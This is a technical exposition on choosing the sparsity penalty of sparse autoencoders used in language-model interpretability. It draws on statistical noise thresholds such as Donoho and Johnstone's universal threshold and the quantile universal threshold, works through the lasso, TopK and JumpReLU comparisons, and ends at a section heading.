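# Setting the sparsity penalty of a sparse autoencoder from a noise threshold

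## How a sparse autoencoder's penalty works and how it is chosen now

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can inspect. Its training loss is the error in rebuilding the larger network's activity plus a penalty that grows as more parts come into use. A weight, lambda (λ), sets how much the penalty counts. Most researchers choose λ by trying several values and comparing the results. Statisticians have a more principled rule for penalties of this kind, the universal threshold, which sets the cutoff at about the largest value that pure noise would produce. Nobody seems to have published a test of that rule on an SAE.

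### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer produces a vector of d numbers, called the activation. The dimension d is 512 in the small open model Pythia-70M and 4,096 in Qwen3-8B. A single coordinate of this vector often responds to several unrelated things, so it is a poor guide to what the model represents.

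In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied an explanation for this. If a network represents each feature of its input as a direction in the space of activations, it can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. This is possible because a space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Their toy networks had five features and two dimensions. When features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers warn that it is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

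Superposition causes interference, which makes one active feature look like a faint version of its neighbours. *Math for AI safety* (2026) works through the pentagon, where neighbouring directions are 72° apart. If two neighbours are both active at strength 1, projecting the activation onto the first gives 1 + cos 72° = 1.31 instead of 1. By the same arithmetic, if only the second is active, the projection onto the first gives 0.31, even though the first feature is absent. Any method that reads features by projection must discard the 0.31 and keep the 1.

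### The loss, and what the penalty does to one coefficient

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used an SAE to look for these directions. An SAE has one hidden layer of p units, called latents. The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix, adds a bias, and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

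c = ReLU(Wx + b)

The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of p directions, x̂ = Dc, often plus a constant vector. Each column of D is an atom, and together the atoms form the dictionary. Training minimises, on average over many tokens,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_p)

Since ReLU leaves no negative values, the sum in the penalty equals the sum of absolute values, the L1 norm. L0 is the average number of latents active per token, and the expansion factor is p divided by d.

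Unless the atoms' lengths are fixed or included in the penalty, training could halve every coefficient and double every atom, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues rescaled the atoms to length one. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) instead multiplied each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its atom.

To see what λ does, take a single atom of length one. Let x now be the projection of the activation onto that atom, and choose c ≥ 0 to minimise (x − c)² + λc. Setting the derivative to zero gives c = x − λ/2. If x is below λ/2, this is negative, so the best choice is c = 0. The penalty thus acts as a threshold at λ/2, and it also subtracts λ/2 from every projection above the threshold. With λ = 1, a projection of 0.4 becomes 0 and a projection of 3 becomes 2.5. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with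 Gated Sparse Autoencoders* calls this unwanted side effect shrinkage, and avoids it by deciding which latents are active separately from estimating their size.

A trained SAE no longer contains λ, but λ's effect remains in the encoder bias. In the one-atom case, the best bias is exactly −λ/2. A rule for setting λ is therefore a rule for how large a projection must be before a latent turns on.

### The lasso and dictionary learning

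The SAE loss is close to an older problem in statistics. Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2010), in *Task-Driven Dictionary Learning*, set out the two versions that matter here. If the dictionary D is fixed in advance, one looks for the coefficients that minimise

½‖x − Dc‖² + λ(|c₁| + … + |c_p|)

This is the lasso, a least-squares regression with an L1 penalty. The factor ½ in the lasso puts its threshold at λ instead of λ/2, so a penalty taken from lasso theory must be doubled before it is used in the usual SAE loss.

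In dictionary learning, D is unknown too, so one minimises the average loss over both the coefficients and the atoms, limiting each atom's length to at most one. Mairal and colleagues trace the idea to Olshausen and Field, who used it to model cells in the visual cortex. The lasso is convex, so all its minima are equally good, but dictionary learning is not convex, and two runs from different starting points can end with different dictionaries.

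An SAE is a form of dictionary learning that computes the coefficients in one pass through the encoder, whereas the lasso solves for them jointly. In the pentagon, when only the second feature is active, the lasso gives the first a coefficient of zero for any positive λ, because the second atom already accounts for the activation. An encoder that projects onto the atoms gives the first feature 0.31 instead. Removing this takes a bias of −0.31, which also cuts the second feature's coefficient from 1 to 0.69. An SAE's threshold therefore has to remove interference between features as well as any noise.

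### TopK and JumpReLU

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped λ in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents for each token, sets the others to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone. This removes the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty and lets the researcher set L0 directly. But every token gets k latents regardless of how many features it contains. Pure noise would also get k latents, since some k values are always the largest. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* relaxes this constraint by fixing only the average number of latents per token over a batch.

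*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) keeps λ but multiplies it by the number of active latents. Each latent in a JumpReLU SAE has its own cutoff θ. Values above θ pass unchanged, and values below it become zero. With one atom, this loss keeps x only if x² exceeds λ, so the threshold is √λ and the values that are kept are not shrunk. The number of active latents changes in steps as θ varies, so a single token gives no gradient for θ. The paper instead estimates the gradient of the *average* loss from tokens whose values fall close to the cutoff. Training then raises θ when zeroing a latent right at the cutoff adds less than λ to the reconstruction error, and lowers θ when it adds more. Training learns the cutoffs for a given λ, but someone still has to choose λ.

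### How researchers set λ, k and width

Researchers usually train several SAEs of the same width with different values of λ or k, plot reconstruction error against L0, and pick a point on the curve. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), for instance, trained 90 SAEs on three base models, covering five architectures at six target sparsity levels. For *Gemma Scope 2*, Google's open suite of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with different target values of L0. Their penalty grows with the squared distance between the actual L0 and the target, so sparsity is set by choosing the target rather than λ. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) quotes the ranges on the public model cards: about 10 to 20 active latents for the small setting, 30 to 60 for medium and 60 to 150 for big.

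SAEs released in 2026 tend to fix the number of active latents rather than set a penalty coefficient. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) has TopK SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) trained eight TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, and *Safety Dictionary Top-K* is a research release with one dictionary shared between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) still set a coefficient for its JumpReLU SAEs, while *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), on spatial reasoning, and *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) kept the plain L1 penalty. The table lists them with SAEs from 2023 to 2025, including the three that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet for *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

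| Source | Type | Width | Sparsity setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | ReLU, L1 | 2 × d | λ = 0.00086 |
| Templeton and colleagues | ReLU, L1 | 1, 4 and 34 million | λ = 5; L0 under 300 |
| McDougall and colleagues | JumpReLU | 16 thousand to 1 million | target L0 of 10 to 150 |
| *Multilingual Steering by Design* | JumpReLU | 8 × d | λ = 5 |
| *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* | ReLU, L1 | 32 × d | λ = 0.001; L0 of 219 to 301 |
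| *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* | ReLU, L1 | 32 × d | λ = 0.052 to 0.079; L0 of 252 to 727 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | TopK | 16 × d or 64 × d | k = 50 or 100 |
| *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* | TopK | 32 × d | k = 32 |
| *Safety Dictionary Top-K* | TopK | 65,536 | k = 64 |

The values of λ differ by a factor of several thousand, but they can't be compared directly because λ depends on the scale of the activations. If all activations are multiplied by 10, λ must also be multiplied by 10 to give the same solution. Anthropic therefore rescales activations so that their average length is √d, which makes a typical coordinate about 1 in size. On that scale, the default λ = 5 puts the one-atom threshold at 2.5. Even then, the same λ can give different sparsity at different sites. In Anthropic's tests on small models,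 λ = 5 gave an L0 of 39 at one site, 70 at another and 33 at a third. L0 was also unstable. Training for twice as long with half as many latents could lower L0 by 30% while changing the reconstruction error by under 1%.

Some of the settings look odd. The protein model's activations have 320 dimensions, but at two of its three layers more than 320 latents are active on an average token, so the SAE uses more numbers to describe an activation than the activation itself contains. The spatial-reasoning SAEs explain over 99% of the variance, but for a 7-billion-parameter model they have 114,688 latents and at most 420,000 training tokens, or fewer than four tokens per latent. Good reconstruction from so little data is weak evidence that the latents correspond to anything.

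Width depends mostly on the computing budget. Templeton and colleagues fitted curves relating loss to computing power and used them to split a fixed budget between more latents and longer training. The Qwen Team tied width to the size of the model's activations. Wider SAEs reconstruct better, but many of their latents can be dead, meaning that they never turn on over a long stretch of text (commonly 10 million tokens). A ReLU latent that is off gets no gradient, so once its inputs all fall below the threshold, it tends to stay off. About 2% of latents were dead in Templeton and colleagues' 1-million-latent SAE and 65% in their 34-million-latent one. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in a 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 by starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the leftover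 error. A later recipe on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread puts a small penalty on latents that fail to fire, which gives them a gradient again.

None of this determines which point on the curve to choose. Researchers cannot choose λ by minimizing the training loss, because changing λ changes the loss. Anthropic notes that losses with different coefficients are not comparable, and picks the coefficient whose features are most useful to its researchers. Templeton and colleagues say they have little confidence that their choice is optimal. Minimizing reconstruction error does not work for choosing k either, since the error keeps falling as k grows. A better curve also does not always mean a better SAE. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by placing atoms throughout the space, but would reveal no structure. When they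 scored the latents directly, a higher L0 improved some scores and worsened others. It made latents harder to explain by simple token patterns, but made the effects of removing a latent more concentrated.

Researchers choose the sparsity level by custom. Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, recalled a rule of thumb that L0 should be 20 to 100 for most models, and the interpretability researcher Joseph Bloom replied that the true number might be very high. The choice matters because experiments with synthetic data suggest that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong features.

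### Three things "real" can mean

Calling an L0 wrong requires a standard for a right answer, and researchers use several. Elhage and colleagues considered a few definitions of a feature and deliberately did not choose one.

The *generative* standard is the closest to statistics. Cunningham and colleagues suppose that each activation is a sparse sum of unknown directions, x = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + …, and want an atom close to every g. A latent is real if its atom matches one of the directions that produced the data. One can check this with synthetic data, but in a language model the true directions are unknown, and the sparse sum is itself a hypothesis.

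Under the *computational* standard, an SAE should find the directions that the network's later layers use. *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the research organisation Apollo Research, argues that these can differ from the directions that best describe the activations. In its clearest example, a network stores blue and red squares and circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents will learn "blue square", "red circle" and so on, because that needs one active latent per object instead of two. According to the post, adjusting the sparsity penalty probably would not help, and a short calculation supports this for the L1 penalty. Suppose each colour and each shape has its own perpendicular direction, at strength 1. For a full reconstruction, the penalty is 2λ with separate latents for colour and shape, and √2 λ, about 1.41λ,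 with a combined latent. Allowing for shrinkage, the combined latent still has the lower loss at every λ that leaves anything active, so no choice of λ recovers colour and shape here.

However, Anthropic found that zeroing or doubling individual latents in a four-layer model tended to disturb the model's predictions more than other changes of the same size. These results, which the team called preliminary, suggest that SAE directions affect the network more than chance would predict, but they do not show that these directions are the units it computes with.

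Under the last standard, which is empirical, a latent is real if it recurs when the SAE is retrained or if it predicts something. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. With 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones, even at matched sparsity. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report 0.80 for TopK SAEs, but this is an average similarity between the dictionaries of two runs, so it does not contradict the 30%.

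A latent that fails to recur across training runs is not necessarily noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that unstable latents have little individual effect on reconstruction or prediction, but reflect low-dimensional subspaces that recur across runs. The SAE divides the same subspace into different latents each time.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) tests whether a latent is associated with a chosen outcome by comparing it with a synthetic decoy. A latent can pass this test without being a direction the network uses. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that SAEs are most valuable for finding which concepts predict an outcome, such as clicks on a headline.

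A noise threshold is most directly relevant to the generative standard. It compares the projection onto an atom with what noise alone would give, and a larger projection counts as a sign that the data contains something besides noise. It is unclear whether a λ set this way would lead an SAE to the directions that generated its activations, because the SAE learns its atoms from those same activations, which are neither independent nor Gaussian. Even if it would, the surviving latents may be no more likely to be ones the network computes with, or ones that reappear in the next run.

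## How a model of pure noise fixes a threshold

The universal threshold comes from a problem in signal processing. In 1994, the statisticians David Donoho and Iain Johnstone considered a signal sampled at p equally spaced points, with Gaussian noise added to every sample. They rewrote the samples as p wavelet coefficients, each of which measures how much the signal resembles a short wave of a certain width at a certain position. A mostly smooth signal with a few jumps has only a few large coefficients, while the noise spreads evenly over all of them. Each observed coefficient is

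y_j = μ_j + σz_j

where μ_j is the true coefficient, σ is the noise level, and the z_j are independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution. They are independent because the wavelets are perpendicular to one another and have length one. An SAE with more atoms than dimensions cannot have perpendicular atoms, so the rule needs an extension before it applies there.

To remove the noise, Donoho and Johnstone used soft thresholding, which moves every coefficient towards zero by λ and stops at zero:

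S(y) = sign(y) · max(|y| − λ, 0)

This is the one-atom SAE calculation again, except that coefficients can be negative (with λ = 3, an observed −4 becomes −1) and the threshold is λ instead of λ/2. The same calculation solves the lasso when the atoms are perpendicular, because the lasso then splits into p separate one-atom problems.

To choose λ, they imagined that there is no signal, so every μ_j is zero. Every surviving coefficient is then a mistake, so λ should be just large enough that usually none survives. The right λ therefore depends on how large the largest of p noise values usually is.

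### The largest of p Gaussian values

Write the threshold as λ = tσ. A noise value survives if |z| > t. The density of a standard Gaussian is φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π), and for every z above t the ratio z/t is greater than 1. Multiplying the density by z/t therefore only makes the integral larger, and the larger integral has a simple answer:

P(z > t) = ∫ₜ^∞ φ(z) dz ≤ ∫ₜ^∞ (z/t) φ(z) dz = φ(t)/t

Values below −t are just as likely, so the expected number of survivors among p noise values is at most

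2p φ(t)/t = √(2/π) · p e^(−t²/2) / t

The factor p has to be cancelled by e^(−t²/2), which happens when t²/2 = log p (logarithms here are natural). This gives t = √(2 log p), and hence the universal threshold

λ = σ√(2 log p)

At this threshold, the expected number of survivors is at most 1/√(π log p), which shrinks to zero as p grows. The chance that at least one survives is no larger than this expected number, so it also shrinks to zero.

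A noticeably lower threshold would not work. At 80% of the universal threshold, e^(−t²/2) is p^(−0.64), so the expected number of noise values that survive grows roughly like p^0.36. For p = 1,024 it is about three. This number also grows with p at any other fixed fraction below 100%, which is why the largest of p noise values lies close to σ√(2 log p) when p is large.

For p = 1,024, log p is 6.93 and the threshold is 3.72σ. The formula 1/√(π log p) gives a 0.21 chance of any false selection. The chance that one noise value exceeds 3.72σ in either direction is q = 0.000197, so the exact chance that at least one of 1,024 does so is 1 − (1 − q)^1024 = 0.18.

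The table below shows the same calculation for other values of p. The value in the second row matches the size of a simulation by Johnstone and Silverman, and the last column gives the threshold that would reduce the chance of a false selection to 5%.

| Number of coefficients p | Universal threshold | Exact chance of any false selection | Threshold for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 3.72σ | 18% | 4.06σ |
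| 10,000 | 4.29σ | 16% | 4.56σ |
| 1,048,576 | 5.27σ | 14% | 5.46σ |
| 34,000,000 | 5.89σ | 12% | 6.04σ |

The threshold rises slowly with p, so a rough estimate of p is enough. An error in σ matters much more, because λ is proportional to σ. The chance of a false selection also falls very slowly as p grows. With 34 million coefficients, the universal threshold still fails to remove pure noise completely about one time in eight. The usual description, that it almost always succeeds, is true in the limit of large p.

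### What the threshold guarantees when there is a signal

A rule that removes pure noise could still be useless, since setting every coefficient to zero would also remove it. Donoho and Johnstone therefore compared soft thresholding with an oracle rule that is given which true coefficients μ_j are larger in magnitude than the noise level σ. The oracle keeps those coefficients as observed, with an expected squared error of σ² each, and sets the others to zero, with a squared error of μ_j² each. Its total expected squared error is the sum of min(μ_j², σ²) over all coefficients.

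Johnstone (1998), in *Oracle Inequalities and Nonparametric Function Estimation*, states the result. With λ = σ√(2 log p), for every possible set of true coefficients,

E‖μ̂ − μ‖² ≤ (2 log p + 1) · (σ² + Σ min(μ_j², σ²))

where μ̂ is the soft-thresholded estimate. In words, soft thresholding has at most 2 log p + 1 times the error of the oracle, after adding one extra σ² to the oracle's error. It needs no information about how many coefficients are real or where they are.

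Suppose that 10 of 1,024 coefficients are real and very large. The oracle's error is 10σ², and keeping every coefficient as observed would give an error of 1,024σ². The inequality bounds the error of soft thresholding by 14.86 × 11σ², or about 163σ². A direct calculation gives 149σ². Each large coefficient contributes a noise error of σ² plus a squared bias of λ² = 2σ² log p from shrinkage, for a total of (2 log p + 1)σ². The noise coefficients contribute only about 0.02σ² in total. The factor in the inequality therefore comes mostly from subtracting λ from real coefficients.

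Without further information about the signal, no method can improve much on the factor 2 log p in the worst case. Johnstone explains that rare real coefficients are hard to tell from the rare extremes of the noise. In the proof, about log p of the p coefficients are real, and their size is chosen so that even an observation somewhat above that size is more likely to be noise. Johnstone also says that smaller thresholds give a lower squared error, and that √(2 log p) is attractive because it is conservative. The inequality bounds the estimation error but does not guarantee that the surviving coefficients are the real ones.

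The threshold will miss weak coefficients. In *Quantile universal threshold*, Diaz Rodriguez and Sardy (2014) give the chance that a coefficient of true size τσ survives as about 1 − Φ(√(2 log p) − τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. For p = 1,024, this is 23% at a size of 3σ, 50% at 3.72σ and 90% at 5σ. They call the region around the threshold the detection edge.

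Nonzero coefficients can be detectable as a group even when each one falls below the universal threshold. *The Pivotal Information Criterion* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that they are undetectable below σ√(2r log p), where r is between 0 and 1 and depends on how sparse they are. This boundary is lower than the universal threshold. Between the two, a test that uses all the coefficients together may show that some are nonzero, although a threshold on single coefficients would usually miss each of them.

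### From wavelets to any dictionary

Johnstone's survey already considers dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions, using a penalty on the *number* of atoms selected. An oracle inequality still holds when the penalty per atom is slightly larger than 2σ² log p, where p is the number of atoms in the dictionary, not the number of dimensions. However, the method has to search all 2^p subsets of the dictionary, so it is more a theoretical benchmark than a practical procedure.

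Diaz Rodriguez and Sardy instead kept the lasso and asked what the universal threshold does for it. In their notation, y is a vector of n observations, X is a matrix with p columns, and β holds the lasso's coefficients. For an SAE, these would be the activation x, the dictionary D and the coefficients c. For any given y, the lasso's coefficients are all zero exactly when λ is at least some value λ₀(y), which Giacobino, Sardy and colleagues (2017) call the zero-thresholding function in *Quantile universal threshold*.

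For the lasso, λ₀(y) follows from comparing the loss at some β with the loss at zero. The difference is

½‖Xβ‖² − βᵀXᵀy + λ‖β‖₁

where ‖β‖₁ is the sum of absolute coefficients. Let M be the largest absolute entry of Xᵀy. The middle term can lower the loss by at most M‖β‖₁, so the difference is at least (λ − M)‖β‖₁. If λ ≥ M, no β does better than zero. If λ < M, take the column that attains M and give it a small coefficient ε with the matching sign. The loss then falls by (M − λ)ε, while the term ½‖Xβ‖² adds only a multiple of ε², which is smaller when ε is small enough. So zero is the solution exactly when λ ≥ M, and

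λ₀(y) = max_j |x_jᵀy|

where x_j is column j. If the columns have length one, λ₀(y) is the size of the largest projection of the data onto any atom.

The quantile universal threshold (QUT) is the upper α-quantile of λ₀(y) when y is pure noise. If α = 0.05, a pure-noise vector has a 5% chance of producing any nonzero coefficient. Giacobino and colleagues describe this as moving the choice of λ "from an unknown scale to a probabilistic scale". The user picks a tolerable chance of error, and the noise and the matrix determine λ.

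The definition works for other penalties too. An elastic net, which adds a squared penalty to the lasso, has the same λ₀(y) as the lasso because the squared penalty is negligible near zero. For a group lasso, which turns groups of coefficients on or off together, λ₀(y) is the largest length of X_gᵀy over the groups g. Giacobino and colleagues also derive λ₀(y) for counts and yes-or-no outcomes. They derive it for matrices as well, where it is the largest singular value.

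### Computing the threshold by simulation

For perpendicular columns of length one, the entries of Xᵀy are independent noise values, and the calculation of the previous pages of statistics applies directly. For most other matrices there is no formula, but simulation is easy. Diaz Rodriguez and Sardy's recipe is as follows:

1. Choose α and a number of simulations M, such as 1,000.
2. Draw a vector of n independent standard Gaussian values.
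3. Multiply it by Xᵀ and record the largest absolute entry.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are M recorded values.
5. Take their (1 − α)-quantile. With M = 1,000 and α = 0.05, this is about the 50th largest value.
6. Multiply the quantile by σ to get λ, and fit the lasso once with that λ.

The recipe solves a lasso problem only in the last step, whereas cross-validation solves one for every candidate λ on every split of the data. A thousand simulations are enough for most purposes, since by the binomial formula the true chance of a false selection would typically lie between 3.6% and 6.4% when the target is 5%. If the matrix is a random sample, Giacobino and colleagues also resample its rows in each simulation.

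Simulation automatically accounts for overlap between atoms. Atoms that point in similar directions have similar projections, so the largest of them tends to be smaller than the largest of p independent values. For the pentagon dictionary, which has five atoms in two dimensions, the threshold at α = 0.05 is 2.41σ, compared with 2.57σ for five independent values. Adding more atoms to the plane could never raise the threshold above 2.45σ, because no projection onto an atom of length one can be longer than the noise vector itself. The formula σ√(2 log p) grows without limit as p increases.

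### Choosing α

Diaz Rodriguez and Sardy set α = 1/√(π log p) to match the universal threshold. The match becomes exact only as p goes to infinity. For 1,024 independent values, α is 0.21 and the resulting threshold is 3.68σ instead of 3.72σ, because the formula slightly overestimates the chance of a false selection. Giacobino and colleagues recommend α = 0.05, which gives 4.06σ. Setting α = 0.01 would give 4.42σ. Gaussian tails are so thin that cutting the chance of a false selection from 21% to 5% raises the threshold by only about 10%.

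Some theory calls for a slightly higher penalty than QUT. When there is a real signal, proofs about the lasso's error usually require λ to exceed the largest noise projection by a factor c greater than 1. *Minimal penalties and the slope heuristics* (2019), a survey of ways to choose penalties, reports that the lasso performs well with a penalty of c times QUT. The survey also notes that this approach requires knowing or approximating the distribution of the data under the null model. The slope heuristics, the survey's main subject, instead estimate the minimal penalty from the observed data.

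### When the noise level is unknown

The recipe multiplies by σ, which is rarely known. Estimating σ from the residuals of a fitted model is circular, because the residuals depend on λ, which depends on σ. Diaz Rodriguez and Sardy list the errors that result. If the model misses real variables, their effect counts as noise and the estimate of σ is too high. Shrinkage also makes it too high, even when the model has selected exactly the right variables. Unnecessary variables that happen to fit the noise make it too low. Giacobino and colleagues address the circularity by searching for a value of σ that roughly reproduces itself. They compute QUT from a candidate value, select variables on one half of the data, estimate σ on the other half, and compare the two values.

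The square-root lasso removes σ from the problem. Belloni, Chernozhukov and Wang (2010), in *Square-Root Lasso*, replaced the squared error in the lasso with its square root. Up to scaling, their method minimises

‖y − Xβ‖ + λ‖β‖₁

For a small β, the first term is approximately ‖y‖ − βᵀXᵀy/‖y‖. The same argument as for the lasso then gives

λ₀(y) = max_j |x_jᵀy| / ‖y‖

If y is pure noise, doubling σ doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so λ₀(y) does not change. Statisticians call such a quantity pivotal. One can simulate it with σ = 1 and use the resulting λ for any true noise level.

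If the atoms have length one, λ₀(y) is the largest absolute cosine between the data and any atom. In 512 dimensions with 1,024 atoms, the 5% threshold is a cosine of about 0.18. For SAEs, a penalty of this kind would not depend on the scale of the activations.

Belloni and colleagues recommend α = 0.05 and c = 1.1. If the noise distribution is uncertain, one can simulate from several candidates, such as the Gaussian and Student distributions with 4 and 8 degrees of freedom, and use the largest resulting penalty. They also prove that the Gaussian penalty remains valid for large samples even if the noise is not Gaussian, provided that its tails are not very heavy and p does not grow too fast relative to n. The proof requires independent errors because it relies on each projection, which is a sum of many errors, being close to Gaussian.

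The square-root lasso has a disadvantage when the signal is strong. Real features increase ‖y‖ as well as the projections, so they make themselves and one another somewhat harder to detect. In Giacobino and colleagues' simulations, the square-root lasso missed more real variables than the ordinary lasso did.

### Control only when nothing is real

QUT is built around data with no signal, and its guarantee about false selections covers only that case. When no variables are real, every selection is false, so the share of false selections is 100% if QUT selects anything and 0% if it selects nothing. The expected share, called the false discovery rate, therefore equals the probability of selecting anything, which is α. Giacobino and colleagues call this control "in the weak sense", as opposed to strong control, which would hold however many variables are real.

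If the atoms are perpendicular, a real feature does not change the projections onto the other atoms, so the chance of a false selection stays below α. This is no longer true when atoms overlap. Suppose two atoms have a cosine of 0.31, like neighbours in the pentagon, and the threshold is λ = 3.72σ. The first feature is real and strong, and the second is absent. The lasso shrinks the first coefficient by λ, which leaves a residual of length λ along the first atom. The projection of this residual onto the second atom is 0.31 × 3.72σ = 1.15σ, so less noise is needed to reach the threshold. The chance of selecting the second atom rises from 0.02% to 0.34%, about 17 times as high.

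The effect is larger for an encoder that only projects onto the atoms. If the first feature has strength 12σ, its projection onto the second atom is 3.7σ, and the encoder selects the absent feature about half the time. If the first feature became stronger, the encoder's error rate would approach 100%, while the lasso's would stay at 0.34%. A threshold calculated from pure noise accounts for how overlap affects the noise, but not for interference from features that are present.

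### Selecting variables and predicting well

The most common way to choose λ for the lasso is cross-validation, which fits the model on part of the data for many values of λ and keeps the value that best predicts the rest. Chetverikov, Liao and Chernozhukov (2016) proved in *On Cross-Validated Lasso* that the resulting model's prediction error shrinks at nearly the fastest possible rate as the sample grows. But *A critical review of LASSO and its derivatives for variable selection* (2020) notes that the λ chosen this way leads to inconsistent selection, meaning that the lasso may not select the right variables even with unlimited data.

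The two aims conflict because raising λ removes false variables but also shrinks every real coefficient more. A false variable with a small coefficient adds little prediction error, so the best predictor includes many of them. The earlier example, with 10 large real coefficients among 1,024 and perpendicular atoms, shows how far apart the two answers can be. The table gives the expected results of four procedures, calculated from the Gaussian distribution.

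| Procedure | False selections | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1,014 | 1,024σ² |
| Soft threshold at 1.95σ | 52 | 62σ² |
| Soft threshold at 3.72σ | 0.2 | 149σ² |
| Select at 3.72σ, then undo the shrinkage | 0.2 | 13σ² |

Among soft thresholds, 1.95σ has the lowest error, and cross-validation would tend to give a value near it, but more than 80% of the coefficients it selects are false. The universal threshold selects almost no false coefficients but has more than twice the error. Selecting coefficients at the universal threshold and then restoring them to their observed size gives both lower error and fewer false coefficients than soft thresholding at 1.95σ. Giacobino and colleagues likewise suggest refitting the selected variables without a penalty when the goal is prediction. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs similarly separate deciding which latents are active from estimating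 their size. This example favours the two-step approach because all the real coefficients are far above the threshold. If many were close to 3σ, the universal threshold would miss most of them, and refitting could not recover them.

Reconstruction error on held-out text is an even worse guide to selection for an SAE than cross-validation is for the lasso. In cross-validation, the model has to predict observations it has not seen, but an SAE's encoder computes its coefficients from the same activation the decoder has to reconstruct, even on held-out text. Extra latents that fit the noise in that activation lower the error, so held-out text tests the dictionary but does not penalise false coefficients.

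Information criteria, another way to choose a model, add a fixed penalty for each variable included. When the atoms are perpendicular and σ is known, this is equivalent to a threshold, because including a variable improves the criterion only if its squared projection exceeds the penalty. The penalty is 2σ² for Akaike's criterion (AIC) and σ² log n for the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where n is the number of observations. The universal threshold corresponds to a penalty of 2σ² log p, which is twice that of BIC when n = p, as in the wavelet problem. With 1,024 coefficients of pure noise, AIC has a threshold of 1.41σ and selects about 161 of them on average. BIC has a threshold of 2.63σ and selects about 9, while the universal threshold selects about 0.2.

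Statisticians classify BIC differently. *Model selection with lasso-zero* (2018) groups it with cross-validation and AIC as a prediction-driven method, and contrasts all three with QUT. Diaz Rodriguez and Sardy say that BIC is known to select few variables and so is also used to identify the relevant ones. BIC differs from QUT most clearly in how it responds to a larger dictionary. BIC's penalty per variable depends on the number of observations, so adding thousands of candidate atoms leaves it unchanged, even though each new atom is another chance for noise to produce a large projection. QUT takes the maximum over all the atoms, so its threshold can rise as the dictionary grows.

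Software for the lasso offers both kinds of rule. *lassopack* (2019) describes a package for the statistics program Stata that includes cross-validation for prediction, four information criteria, and a "rigorous" option that follows Belloni and colleagues in setting the penalty just high enough to dominate the noise. The documentation advises users to choose based on whether they want to predict or to identify the model, and whether their observations are independent and identically distributed.

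## How well the threshold selects variables when there is signal

QUT controls false selections only when the data contain no signal, but people use the lasso because they expect to find some. Most of the evidence about how QUT performs when there is signal comes from simulations, where the researcher decides which variables are real and can count how many a method finds. Researchers report the false discovery rate and the true positive rate, the average share of the real variables that a method selects.

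The simulations are regressions with N observations and P variables. For an SAE, N would be d, the number of coordinates in an activation, and P would be p, the number of atoms.

### When the lasso keeps every real variable

Giacobino, Sardy and colleagues (2015), in *Quantile universal threshold for model selection*, give two conditions under which the lasso with QUT keeps every real variable. The compatibility condition limits how well absent variables can imitate real ones. Let S be the set of s real variables, and consider every coefficient vector β whose absolute values add up to at most L times as much outside S as inside it. The condition requires the smallest value of

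√s · ‖Xβ‖ / ‖β_S‖₁

among these vectors to be a positive number, φ, where β_S holds the coefficients inside S. If φ were zero, absent variables could reproduce some combination of the real ones exactly, using coefficients of limited size.

The real coefficients must also be large enough. Pick a level λ′ slightly below λ, and set L = (λ + λ′)/(λ − λ′). Every real coefficient must then be larger than

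A = 4(λ + λ′)s / φ²

If both conditions hold, the lasso keeps all the real variables with probability at least 1 − α − q, where q is the chance that the largest projection of pure noise falls between λ′ and λ.

This minimum size is much larger than necessary. Suppose 10 of 1,024 perpendicular atoms are real, which makes φ equal to 1. With α = 0.05 and λ′ = 3.88σ, the theorem guarantees a 90% probability of keeping all ten if each coefficient is above 318σ. A direct calculation shows that 6.4σ is enough. The theorem also limits the total size of the false coefficients but not their number, so it doesn't bound the false discovery rate.

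### An abrupt limit on what the lasso can find

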